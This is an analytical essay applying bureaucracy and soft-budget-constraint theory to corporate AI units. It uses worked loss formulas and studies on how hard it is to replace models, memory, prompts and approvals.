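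Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that managers may care less about the total budget than about what is left after paying for the promised output. *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureau* (Claar 1998) uses their term for this surplus, the "discretionary budget", and lists what it might buy, including redecorated offices, conference trips and coffee mugs with the bureau's logo. David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* makes the same point with two imaginary bureaucrats. One has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. The other, with $1 million and no duties, clearly has the better job.

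If the objection is right, the money buys something different, but the sponsor is little better off. Spencer's *Outside Information and the Degree of Monopoly Power of a Public Bureau* (1980) compares the two models and shows that a bureau seeking a surplus produces the right amount of output but charges so much that the sponsor still gains nothing. An approver dealing with an AI unit should therefore look for waste within the useful work, such as an expensive model doing simple jobs, as well as for useless extra work.

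Spencer's own objection implies a stronger position for the sponsor. The bureau can impose all-or-nothing terms only if it can withhold its output and the sponsor knows almost nothing about costs. If the sponsor knows just that, at some level of output, the average cost is no more than the value of the last unit of output, it can insist on a price per unit and choose the quantity itself. The bureau then has at most the power of an ordinary monopolist, and the likely problem becomes too little output rather than too much.

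Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature is unrealistically passive, because it announces the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the bureau choose. They gave the legislature a more active role. In the version most favourable to it, a legislative committee keeps its valuation secret, says it will pay a flat price per unit, and makes the bureau state first how much it would supply at each price. A bureau that wants the largest budget promises as much as each price will cover, which reveals its true average cost. The committee then chooses the best quantity. This result holds even though Miller and Moe keep Niskanen's assumption that the reversion budget is zero.

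The result weakens if the managers want a surplus instead of a large budget, because they then offer less at each price and the committee buys less than would be best. The result also depends on keeping the value of the unit's work secret from its managers, which may be hard with an AI unit. The chief executive probably learns what order routing saves from the unit's own reports, so the head of logistics knows too. If she has told shareholders about the savings, they are public knowledge.

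Miller and Moe also point out that committees, not bureaus, present the full legislature with a yes-or-no choice. If a committee wants much more of the service than other legislators do, Niskanen's oversized budgets can return. Something similar could happen in a company if requests reach the chief executive through a head of operations who is keen on AI and brings her only one figure. She may mistake the budget he wants for what the unit needs.

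The evidence that bureaus behave as Niskanen described is not strong. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), which claimed to be the first direct test of his ideas, derived predictions about the demand for public services and about public agencies' demand for labour. Existing research supported neither set. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) remarks that the budget-maximising bureaucrat is the main idea political economists have taken from Niskanen's 1971 book, although the book is much richer.

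The weakness of this assumption matters less for AI units than it might seem. Romer and Rosenthal show that their result barely changes if the setter merely wants more than most voters do and stops at the amount it considers best. A head of logistics who sincerely overrates the next improvement is enough, and the software need not want anything. But someone or something must still prevent the approver from choosing the smaller budget. As head of the company, she can approve 10 when the managers ask for 20.

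### How an increase becomes all or nothing

She can't do that if the smaller budget is no longer available, or if she can't tell what it would buy. This could happen with an AI unit in at least four ways, none of which anyone has to plan.

An indispensable unit can spend more than the approver would have allowed by overspending before it asks for more money. Suppose its budget for the year is 10, but from January it spends at a rate of 20 a year. By the end of June the money is gone and the reversion budget for the rest of the year is zero, though nobody chose that. Running for six more months at the higher rate would cost 10 and produce 52, a net gain of 42. Running at the old rate would cost 5 and produce 50, a net gain of 45. If the approver can return the unit to its old settings, she will do so and pay 5. If she can't, she will pay 10, because otherwise she gets nothing. In both cases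 the unit has already spent 5 more in the first half of the year than she would have approved.

An AI unit could easily overspend by accident. An agent that retries failed steps, or starts checking its work more thoroughly, spends faster even though nobody requested an increase. The approver would need weekly figures comparing spending with the plan, a log of which change raised spending and when, and a working copy of the earlier settings. A spending cap would reveal the problem sooner, but she would still have to decide what to do when the unit reached it.

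A unit's request can combine useful and useless spending. Claar notes that the things a bureau buys with its surplus appear to the sponsor to contribute to the bureau's output. In an AI unit, the useless part may be even harder to see because it needn't be a separate item. If the routing unit sends every order through the same expensive model, the bill shows one large charge for routing. The expense may be justified for hard orders but not for easy ones, and the chief executive can't strike out the charge for easy orders because the bill doesn't list it separately.

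To separate them, she would need costs and results for each type of order, and a sample of orders that the company has run through both the expensive model and a cheaper one. If the cheaper model handles the easy orders equally well, she can refuse to pay for the expensive model on those orders and keep it for the rest.

Niskanen thought that a bureau with money to spare had no incentive to reveal its minimum cost, or even to find out what it was. Probably nobody knows an AI unit's minimum cost, because the unit has never run on less than it gets now. Its managers may therefore overstate in good faith what it needs.

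Claar calculates what this ignorance costs when only the bureau knows its cost per unit of output. If the sponsor wants an honest report, it must design a scheme under which exaggerating does not pay. In Claar's solution the sponsor sets a price of

*P*(*θ*) = *θ* + *F*(*θ*) / *f*(*θ*),

where *θ* is the true extra cost of one more unit of output, *f* describes how likely the sponsor thought each possible cost was, and *F*(*θ*) is the probability it gave to a cost of *θ* or less. (A separate lump sum, which may be negative, goes with the price.) Suppose the chief executive thinks that routing another thousand orders could cost anything from $5 to $15, all equally likely, and the true figure is $8. The formula gives a price of $11. If good records had narrowed the range to between $7 and $9, it would give $9.

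An approver is better placed here than most of Niskanen's sponsors were. A company can often run a copy of an AI unit on last month's orders with half the computing budget and compare the results, whereas a legislature can't run a second Department of Defense on half the money. Spencer doubts that a sponsor can learn much from a subordinate who reveals the true costs, since the sponsor may suspect the subordinate's motives and the subordinate would find it hard to prove the claim. A test avoids some of this difficulty because the finance department can repeat it. Old orders can't show everything, such as how carriers would respond to different routing, so a short live trial on part of the business would be a useful check.

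An increase can look cheaper than it is when part of its cost is shared with an essential service. Suppose carrier negotiation needs 4 of new computing and a larger data feed costing 6. Order routing, which is essential, also uses the feed, so the accounts department charges the 6 to routing. The increase then appears to cost 4 and be worth 4, which seems harmless, while the cost of routing appears to rise from 10 to 16. An approver who would have refused the increase at its full price of 10 may approve it.

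The accounts can also overstate what a refusal would save. If routing would have needed the larger feed anyway, refusing the negotiation project saves only 4, even if the accounts department has charged that project the full 10. The approver needs to know how much less the company would pay if it dropped the new work and kept the old. An average or a fair share of the bill doesn't measure that.

If negotiation and order routing share one credential and one budget, negotiation can use up the money that routing needs, and the approver may be unable to stop one without stopping both. An engineer may have set it up this way because one key was easier to manage than two. Separate credentials, usage records for each job, and a list of which jobs depend on which data would let her stop the negotiation while orders continue to go out.

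Better records and a separable design let the approver refuse the second 10, but they do little to help her refuse the first. If routing really cannot run on less than 10 and its money has run out, she can only grant the full 10 or let routing stop, however good the accounts are.

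## How indispensable must a unit be before refusal stops being credible?

An approver who can only pay for a unit or let it stop needs to know what would be lost if it stopped. Dewatripont and Maskin's model doesn't show how to calculate this for software that does a daily job. The test below is a new application of their idea to AI units. It is only arithmetic, and nobody has checked it against data.

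### The loss from refusing

If the approver refuses, her loss is

*L* = *v* × *T* × (1 − *f*) + *S* + *w*.

- *v* is the value of the unit's work per day.
- *T* is the replacement time, in days.
- *f* is the share of that value which the fallback, such as staff or older software, can deliver at once.
- *S* is the cost of switching, including what the replacement costs to run until the next budget begins.
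- *w* is the spillover, meaning the loss to other units and departments that rely on this one.

Let *L* be the approver's loss if it refuses a rescue, and let *C* be the cost of the rescue. In a single encounter, refusal is credible only if *L* is less than *C*. If *L* is greater, the unit is indispensable.

Take the order-routing unit from the earlier example at ten times the size, so that keeping it going for the last three months of the year would cost *C* = $3 million. Its work is worth $0.4 million a day, a replacement would take 30 days, and staff could deliver a quarter of the value in the meantime. Switching would cost $2 million, and no other unit depends on it. In millions of dollars,

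*L* = 0.4 × 30 × 0.75 + 2 + 0 = 11.

The chief executive pays $3 million to avoid losing $11 million. She would also pay if the managers asked for $10 million, provided she could not offer them less. This is the same situation as the zero reversion budget, and *L* is the most the managers could get.

### Which figures matter most?

The table gives the value each variable would need to reach, with the others unchanged, for the loss to fall to $3 million.

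| Variable | Starting value | Value at which *L* = $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Daily value, *v* | $400,000 | About $44,000 |
| Replacement time, *T* | 30 days | About 3 days |
| Fallback share, *f* | 25% | About 92% |
| Switching cost, *S* | $2 million | None (*L* is still $9 million when *S* is zero) |

For the same percentage change, daily value and replacement time affect the loss most. Cutting either by 10% lowers the loss by $900,000, whereas cutting the switching cost by 10% lowers it by only $200,000. Each extra 10 percentage points of fallback coverage lowers it by $1.2 million.

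No single change is likely to make refusal credible here, but two together might. If a replacement took 10 days and the fallback covered 75%, the loss would be 0.4 × 10 × 0.25 + 2 = $3 million, the same as the cost of the rescue. A slightly better fallback would then let the chief executive refuse. However, the loss cannot fall below the switching cost, so if that were $3.5 million, she would pay for the rescue even if the replacement were ready that afternoon.

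The unit's daily value is hard to estimate because it should count only what the company loses for good. The first week of an outage costs little if customers will wait for their orders, but it costs more than a week's profit if they go to a competitor and stay there. The daily value also depends on the date, so a unit that runs out of money just before the Christmas rush is harder to refuse than one that runs out in February, even if the two rescues cost the same.

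The replacement time is uncertain too, and the average can mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a replacement takes 10 days and a 10% chance that it takes 210, because of some problem nobody foresaw. The average is still 30 days and the average loss still $11 million. But the likely loss is $5 million and the unlucky one is $65 million. An approver who expects to lose her job in the unlucky case will probably give it more than its share of weight. (AI units have their own reasons for long replacement times, which need separate treatment.)

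An approver may also lose more from a rescue than the money it pays out. *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft Budget Constraints in Newfoundland* (Guo, 2025) models a province whose political cost of rescuing a town rises faster than the sum it pays, because the public objects to very large bailouts. Similarly, a chief executive who has to explain a $3 million overrun to her board may count it as a loss of more than $3 million. This makes refusal more credible, but here it would be enough only if she counted the overrun as a loss of more than $11 million.

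The test also treats the rescue as all or nothing. If the chief executive can pay $1 million to keep the unit running for one month and build the replacement in that time, she spends $3 million including the switching cost and loses no orders. The full rescue costs the same, so she might as well let the unit go. The $11 million loss therefore applies only if work on a replacement doesn't begin until the old unit stops.

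How the managers act during the year depends on their own estimates of *L* and *C*, because Kornai's *p* is a belief. If the head of logistics thinks a replacement would take months, he will expect a rescue even if the engineers could do it in three days. The chief executive may not know better, because her figures for daily value and replacement time probably come from him.

### What if the unit asks every year?

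A single encounter makes refusal look worse than it often is. Suppose the unit will run short by $3 million every year. Let *d* be the yearly discount factor, the value today of a dollar received a year from now. Paying every time then costs

*C* + *dC* + *d*²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − *d*).

If one refusal would end the requests for good, the chief executive should compare this whole sum with a single loss of *L*. She gains by refusing when

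*d* > 1 − *C* / *L* = 1 − 3/11 ≈ 0.73.

Most companies would meet this condition, because a discount factor of 0.73 corresponds to a discount rate of about 37% a year, and few companies are so impatient. At 10% a year, the stream of requests costs $33 million, three times the loss from refusing. So the objection that an approver can always refuse is much stronger when she expects to face the same request repeatedly.

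The assumption that one refusal ends the requests is weak. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and suppose that the approver goes back to paying if it doesn't. Refusing now then saves *C* + *r* × *dC* / (1 − *d*).

| Discount factor, *d* | Cost of paying every year | Smallest *r* at which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $10 million | None |
| 0.80 | $15 million | 67% |
| 0.90 | $30 million | 30% |
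| 0.95 | $60 million | 14% |

A patient approver can refuse even if she doubts that refusing will work, but an impatient one needs to be fairly sure that it will.

A chief executive who is about to leave gets few of the later savings from refusing. With *d* at 0.9, avoiding four yearly payments, including this year's, is worth $10.3 million to her, and avoiding five is worth $12.3 million. She would need to expect at least five requests during her time in the job for refusal to be worthwhile. If she doesn't know when she will leave but has a 20% chance of going each year, her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the threshold. The company keeps saving after she leaves, so its owners might want her to refuse when she would rather pay.

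A known leaving date makes an approver's refusals even less credible. In her last year she has no later requests to deter, so she pays, and managers who realise this will ask again that year however firmly she refused before. Refusing in the year before therefore gains her nothing, so she pays then too. If everyone reasons this way, the same argument applies to every earlier year, and the prospect of future requests no longer gives her a reason to refuse. Real managers probably don't reason so far ahead, but the last year or two of a chief executive's term may be a good time to ask for money.

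Refusing might also shorten the chief executive's time in the job. *Soft Budget Constraints, Taxes, and the Incentive to Cooperate* models an administration of many decision makers who can overspend their official budgets because monitoring is limited, and whose tenure depends on how they behave. Her tenure could similarly depend on whether she refuses. The company would see an $11 million outage this autumn, while the savings would arrive in small amounts over many years, possibly under a successor.

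The company can also lose the gain from refusing if the unit's successor is equally indispensable. It still has orders to route after it closes the old unit, so it builds a new one. Within a year, the staff who covered the gap have moved to other work and the new unit's budget is running low. If the new unit's managers regard the earlier refusal as a judgment on the old system, they will expect a rescue, and the chief executive will have lost $11 million to save $3 million. If the same head of logistics runs both units and remembers what happened, the earlier refusal may still keep that person from expecting a rescue.

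Finally, the unit may not learn from refusal. A refusal lowers *p* only for people, or possibly agents, who form expectations about rescue and act on them. It does not prevent a shortfall caused by more orders or by an agent that retries failed steps too often. An agent that never asks for money, like Ramp's coding agents, or that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, would learn nothing from a refusal. Its engineers can learn from the refusal and change the agent's settings, but then it matters whether the refusal has consequences for them.

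However, if other units are watching, refusing one may deter the others too. Suppose three units each ask for $3 million a year and refusing one would end all the requests. The threshold for *d* then falls from 0.73 to 1 − 9/11, or about 0.18, so almost any approver would refuse.

In Guo's model, a province's hard budget for its towns sustains itself if governments' discount factor is above a threshold, meaning that they give enough weight to the future. The history of Newfoundland and Labrador suggests that repeated dealings are not enough on their own. The province and its towns deal with each other every year, and towns need a minister's approval for long-term borrowing. Yet when commodity prices fell, most recently in 2015 and 2016, the province repeatedly took over municipal debts and extended repayments. Because the towns had seen more rescues than refusals, they had reason to expect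 another rescue.

### What if other units stop too?

The spillover, *w*, was zero in the worked example, but it can make even a minor unit indispensable. Suppose the wholesaler has a small unit that checks delivery addresses. Its own work is worth $20,000 a day, a replacement takes 10 days, the fallback covers half the work in the meantime, and switching costs $100,000. Without any spillover, the loss from stopping the unit is $200,000, so the chief executive can refuse a rescue that costs $500,000.

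Now suppose order routing can't handle unchecked addresses and loses $200,000 a day while the checker is down. Over 10 days, this spillover adds $2 million and brings the total loss to $2.2 million, so she pays. Someone who counted only the loss of the checker's own output would have wrongly expected her to refuse, so the test must also count losses to whoever uses that output.

Losses can also grow faster than the number of units that stop. Suppose two copies of the order-routing unit, serving different regions, run out of money together. The same engineers must replace both, so the first outage lasts 30 days and the second 60. The total loss is 9 + 18 + 4 = $31 million, while the rescues cost $6 million. With three units, the loss is $60 million and the rescues cost $9 million. The ratio of loss to rescue cost therefore rises from 3.7 for one unit to 6.7 for three.

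*Inertial Credit and Opportunistic Arrears in Transition* (Perotti, 1998) builds a model on this kind of effect for state firms in Eastern Europe after communism. Governments tightened bank credit to make these firms reform, and many responded by not paying each other. A firm gives trade credit when it lets a buyer pay later, and trade credit that is overdue becomes arrears.

The model works as follows.

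1. The central bank announces how many firms will get bank loans.
2. Each firm decides whether to reform. Reforming is costly, but a reformed firm can pay its own way and sell to customers who have cash. An unreformed firm is stuck with its old customer and must sell on credit if that customer has no money.
3. The central bank sees how many firms are about to fail. It can't tell good firms from bad ones, so it rescues all of them or none.

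Let *e* be the share of firms that would fail without a rescue. A rescue causes inflation, which gives the central bank a loss of *a* × *e*, where *a* measures how much it dislikes inflation. Refusing gives it a loss of *e*², because each failure does more harm as failures become more common. The central bank therefore rescues the firms when *e* is at least as large as *a*. Nobody knows *a* in advance, but everyone knows that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some upper limit *A*. The chance of a rescue is then *e* / *A*, up to a maximum of 1. If *A* is 0.8, the chance is 12.5% when 10% of firms would fail and 50% when 40% would.

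A firm in trouble is safer when many others are in trouble too. Each firm that puts off reform makes it easier for others to do the same, because it will sell to them on credit and adds to the number of firms the central bank would have to let fail. Even firms that could have reformed may then wait for a bailout.

When the central bank has a strong reputation and reform is fairly cheap, tighter credit produces more reform. When its reputation is weak and reform is expensive, tightening increases reform at first but eventually reduces it, because so many firms run out of money that a bailout becomes likely and they lose their incentive to reform. A company that cuts every AI unit's budget by half on the same day could see the same effect. If most of the units run short in the autumn, their managers may reasonably conclude that the cuts can't last.

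The events that prompted the model fit it reasonably well. In Russia, arrears between firms rose from less than a tenth of total bank credit in December 1991 to more than twice total bank credit in June 1992, and the central bank then expanded its lending to clear them. Romania bailed firms out in December 1990, and within nine months arrears had risen eightfold. After a second bailout in late 1991, arrears began to grow again. Loss-making firms accounted for only 15% of Romanian arrears in 1992, which suggests that many healthier firms had also run up arrears. In a 1993 survey of Bulgarian state firms with large arrears, 68% expected a bailout, and one soon followed.

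Other evidence weakens the case that spillover forces a rescue. Perotti notes that Poland, Latvia, Estonia and the former Czechoslovakia resisted the pressure and managed to control inflation. *Cash Constraints and Credit Corsets* argues that arrears rise only for a while, as the hard budget starts to bite, and then level off, so governments should not panic into a bailout. But Hildebrandt (2002), in *Inter-enterprise arrears in transition economies*, found signs in firm-level data that trade credit in these countries, besides its ordinary business use, could harm other firms. It seems the spillover was real but frightened governments could overestimate it. An approver could make the same mistake if her staff describe the first bad week of an outage as if it will keep getting worse.

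Coricelli and Milesi-Ferretti (1993), in *On the credibility of big bang programs*, describe a route through wages instead of trade credit. If workers believe that the government can't accept high unemployment, they may expect it to rescue their firms in bad times and so demand wages the firms can't afford. A harsh reform programme can then do worse than a gradual one, since the job losses it causes make it less credible. An AI unit pays no wages, but a vendor that knows the company can't let order routing stop might charge more for the model the unit runs on. Part of the rescue money would then go to the vendor.

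A chief executive has an advantage over Perotti's central bank because she can usually look at her units one by one. She can rescue order routing and refuse the unit that writes the staff newsletter. She loses this advantage if she adopts a blanket rule that no unit will ever get more money, because the rule is credible only if she would keep it in the hardest case. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* reaches a similar result for governments. A policy of no rescues is best only if the first dollar of rescue costs the government enough to outweigh the case for paying it, even at the level of local need where that case is strongest. If everyone knows the company would make an exception for order routing, the managers of other units may start to look for reasons why they deserve one too.

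### Does dependence give departments power?

Long before AI units existed, sociologists studied the similar question of why some departments get their way when the organisation chart gives them no special authority.

The basic idea, from Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), is that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Dependence rises with how much the second party wants what the first provides, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. In the test, the daily value roughly measures how much the approver wants what the unit provides, while the replacement time and the fallback measure how easily the approver can get it elsewhere.

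An approver can depend on an AI unit even if the unit depends on her more. The unit's dependence may not give her much power, because dependence in Emerson's sense requires wanting something. A threat to stop an agent that doesn't care whether it continues works only through the people who run it.

Michel Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) describes French state tobacco factories where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, and the written instructions had disappeared, so nobody else could look up what to do. Neither the production workers nor the supervisors could check what the maintenance workers said about a repair. This gave them considerable power over people who were formally their equals or superiors.

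Under the test, a stopped machine had a high daily value, almost no fallback and a long replacement time for the person who could fix it. The missing instructions matter most for the comparison because they kept the replacement time long. An AI unit could also take a long time to replace, without anyone hiding anything, if its working procedures exist only in its own settings and memory.

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) turned such observations into a general theory. They traced departments' power to the division of labour rather than to individuals or their rank. They expected a department to be more powerful if it copes with uncertainty for other departments, is hard to replace, and does central work. Work is more central if it connects with more departments (pervasiveness) and if stopping it would affect the organisation's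 final output more quickly and severely (immediacy).

| Source of a department's power | Closest part of the test |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of replacing it | *T*, *f* and *S* |
| Immediacy | *v* |
| Pervasiveness | *w* |
| Coping with uncertainty | No direct equivalent |

The test matches the sociologists' theory closely, considering that the theory was about people in departments. They may differ less over uncertainty than they seem to, because uncertainty can affect both the daily value and the replacement time in the test. If an AI unit deals with strikes, storms and late lorries, its work is worth more on bad days and a replacement takes longer to learn it. But a unit that does dull, predictable work could also be indispensable by the test, and it would have less power according to the sociologists' theory.

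Hinings and colleagues tested the theory in *Structural conditions of intraorganizational power* (1974) by comparing 28 departments, including some in breweries in western Canada. They found that no single source of power was enough to put a department near the top. The most powerful departments scored well on all of them. This finding fits the part of the test that multiplies the daily value, the replacement time and the uncovered share, since a valuable unit that can be replaced in an hour causes almost no loss. It fits the rest less well, because a large enough spillover alone can make a unit indispensable. With only 28 departments, the study provides little evidence about which combinations matter.

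### University budgets

Studies of universities are more relevant to soft budgets because they look at which departments get money. Salancik and Pfeffer argued in *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making* (1974) that departments get power mainly by supplying resources the university values. An AI unit that brings in revenue, or that the chief executive can mention to investors, might gain influence in the same way.

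A companion paper, *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1974), studied how power affected departmental budgets at one university. The researchers measured power by interviewing department heads and by using records to count each department's seats on major university committees. The two measures correlated, which suggests that the interviews reflected more than gossip. More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after the researchers controlled for workload, national rank and number of faculty.

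They also followed each department over time and calculated how closely its budget and teaching staff tracked its workload. The link was weaker in the more powerful departments. A weak department that lost students tended to lose money too, while a powerful one was better protected. This looks a lot like a soft budget, since something other than workload was supporting the powerful departments' funding.

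It doesn't establish that the university needed a department too much to refuse it, though. A department with many committee seats may do well because its members vote on budgets, even if the university could close it without much trouble. An AI unit has no committee seat, but its manager might, and a company could mistake the manager's influence for the unit's indispensability.

Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found that departments' coalitions were easiest to see in budget decisions when money was relatively scarce. This is awkward for an approver, because she also most needs to refuse when money is scarce. When money is plentiful, she can learn little from a budget that follows the workload about which units would resist a cut.

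### Which way does the causation run?

In all of these studies, cause and effect are hard to separate. A department may get more money because the university depends on it, but more money can also help it hire better researchers, win more grants and become harder to do without. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* (1996) proposes that power and resources sustain each other in this way. It also found that the effect of a department's power varied with positional power, so formal rank and dependence can be hard to separate too.

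AI units could go through a similar cycle. A company gives a unit a larger budget, moves more work to it and lets the old staff go. By the time anyone applies the test, the unit would take a long time to replace and the fallback is small, partly because of the earlier budget increases. Indispensability and funding would be strongly correlated, but that wouldn't show that the unit got its first increase because it was indispensable.

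Another problem is that studies often measure both dependence and power by asking for opinions, which may come from the same people. Dulz found that perceived departmental power correlated highly with perceived environmental complexity. Someone who finds a department's work baffling may assume that it is important. Pfeffer and Salancik partly avoided this problem by using committee records, but most of the theory's other variables are harder to find in archives.

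Later work has not settled the matter. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was still open to an older complaint that such models neglect how people gain and use power. This seems a fair worry about AI units too, because the time needed to replace one depends partly on people's decisions about which jobs to give it, whether to keep the old software and who would hold the passwords.

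The sociologists' results support the choice of variables more than the exact formula. None of these studies compared the cost of losing a department with the cost of funding it, so they can't show that power jumps when *L* exceeds *C*. A much better test would look at departments that became easier to replace for a reason unrelated to their budgets, such as an outside supplier starting to offer the same service. If refusals soon became more common for those departments but not for similar ones without such a supplier, that would suggest that dependence had been protecting their funding.

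## What makes an AI unit hard to replace when models can be copied and swapped?

Crozier's maintenance workers had power because nobody else could repair the machines. An AI model seems easy to replace, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that whoever holds it can copy. If the order-routing unit became too expensive, the wholesaler could in principle start up another model that evening. The replacement time would then be about a day, and almost no AI unit would be indispensable.

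The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a hosting partner, but open-weight models are close in capability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Other estimates are somewhat longer. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, judged the leading open-weight model of June 2026 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, to be about eight months behind. On cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six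 to seven months as of October 2026.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of CAISI's results fit this. On a well-known public coding test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on CAISI's own unpublished test they scored 42% and 78%.

The open models are also much cheaper to run than the older closed systems they match, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

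For many ongoing jobs, a half-year lag between the best models and those anyone can download hardly matters. If the wholesaler's unit routed orders well enough last winter on the best model then available, a downloadable model can probably do it now. The lag would matter only for work that the newest models have just made possible.

### The model is only part of the unit

But the chief executive would be stopping a whole unit, which also includes permissions, data and procedures that she can't download. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to a Pentagon contractor says that swapping the models is simple but that the integrations and security approvals around them take much longer.

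The code is often easy to change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 code changes in which public software projects seemed to be moving off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. In 93% of them, the developers simply replaced one model's name with another's. The size of the change depended on what the application did with the model.

| Type of application | Lines added (median) |
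|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads the answers | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 155 |
| Uses a model the developers trained further on their own data | 693 |

The last type needs the most work because developers have to repeat the extra training, which applies only to the old model. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the simplest applications still needed only about 7 lines, while the other three types needed 224 to 411.

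The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how long a replacement takes, however. Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the provider had shut the old model down. Only 9% of the late changes arrived within a week of the shutdown, and 27% within a month. Many of the projects were probably hobbies or no longer in use, so a business losing money every day should be faster. But a six-line change can still take weeks, because someone has to notice the failure, find its cause and test the repair.

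The order-routing unit had a replacement time of 30 days. With invented figures, the time might divide up as follows.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Choose a model | 2 |
| Adapt and test the prompts | 10 |
| Rebuild the unit's memory | 5 |
| Obtain permissions and security approval | 10 |
| Try the new unit on some of the orders | 3 |

Even if a perfect model were free and the company didn't have to choose among models, replacing the unit would still take 28 days, and the loss from refusing a rescue would fall only from $11 million to $10.4 million. The company would gain much more by seeking the approvals while its engineers adapted the prompts, which would save 10 days and $3 million without improving any model.

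### What happens to the unit's memory?

A unit that has routed orders for two years may have learned that one carrier misses collections before public holidays, or that one customer refuses deliveries on Fridays. Whether a replacement can use these lessons depends on how the old unit stored them.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well one model answers questions from a memory that another model wrote. They used two small open-weight models and 48 invented histories, each with 160 questions, and stored each history in several forms. When the memory was a set of fixed-format records, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, switching models barely changed accuracy. When the first model had summarised the history in its own words, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points or fell by 13.3, depending on which model took over. One model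 may simply have been better at taking notes, since in an early check its notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and the other's kept 65%.

Poor notes were hard to repair. Goyal and Ray tried to bring the new model up to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Rewriting the inherited notes failed in all 48 cases, while going back to the original history worked in 34 of the 48 in one direction. Two small models can't represent every possible upgrade, and the average penalty over both directions did not clear the five-point threshold set in advance. The repair finding is more useful to a company. If the wholesaler has kept its order records, it can probably rebuild the memory in days. If it has kept only the unit's notes, the replacement can't learn about the Christmas rush until Christmas and may have to relearn other things by getting real deliveries wrong.

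Some agents also store skills, which are written procedures worked out from earlier failures. Whether these transfer is less clear.

- *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) built such a memory with one mid-sized model and gave it unchanged to others. On simulated retail customer service, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 72% to 88% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 76%. In tests on the original model, though, most of the gain came from ordinary software that kept track of unfinished steps.
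- *AgenticSTS* (2026) found that skills built with Gemini helped Gemini win six games out of ten instead of three. Qwen and DeepSeek won none of their five games, with or without the skills.
- In *SkillAdam* (2026), skills tuned on GPT-5.5 kept on average 76% to 81% of their performance when GPT-5.4-mini used them, depending on the tuning method. Some of that loss presumably reflects the smaller model's weakness.
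- *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model did worse with another model's memory than with no memory at all.

Because the results are so mixed, the wholesaler would have to test its own unit's skills on the new model before relying on them. The testing adds to the replacement time even if the skills transfer perfectly.

### Prompts, permissions and approvals

Engineers often spend many months adjusting a unit's prompts, the written instructions it gives its model, and the adjustments may suit only that model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a business search product that passed all its tests on an early version of GPT-4. With the same prompts, it passed 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some of the failures were mundane, such as the newer models mistaking a column called TIMES_LATE for a date. New prompts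 brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. The company's first migration took a couple of months and later ones a couple of weeks, so practice seems to shorten the replacement time.

A failure rate of 2% matters more in a unit that calls its model many times for each job. Tursio makes 33 calls per question on average. If the routing unit made 33 calls per order and each had an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about half of all orders would contain an error. (Tursio's 2% is a share of tests, not of calls, so this is not an estimate of its own error rate.)

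But prompts don't always need much work. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, moved a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month off Claude 3 Haiku. The old prompt worked about as well on the new model as any of the rewritten ones. Experiments that took prompts optimised for one model and used them on others had mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), average accuracy fell by 1.4%, while in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped and 16 did harm. Smaller changes in behaviour can go unnoticed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), an agent's compliance rate under pressure shifted by about 3 percentage points in two of three model swaps.

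Verint, where Casey and colleagues work, ruled out many candidate replacements for its old model before testing because they failed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Of the 11 that passed, two could not reliably produce the required output format, three did not clearly match the old model's accuracy and one was too slow. Only one of the remaining five was available in every region Verint served, and it could not process files, so the company had to adopt two models. The new system was cheaper and at least as good as the old one, but the case shows that a company may have few real alternatives even when many models have similar average scores.

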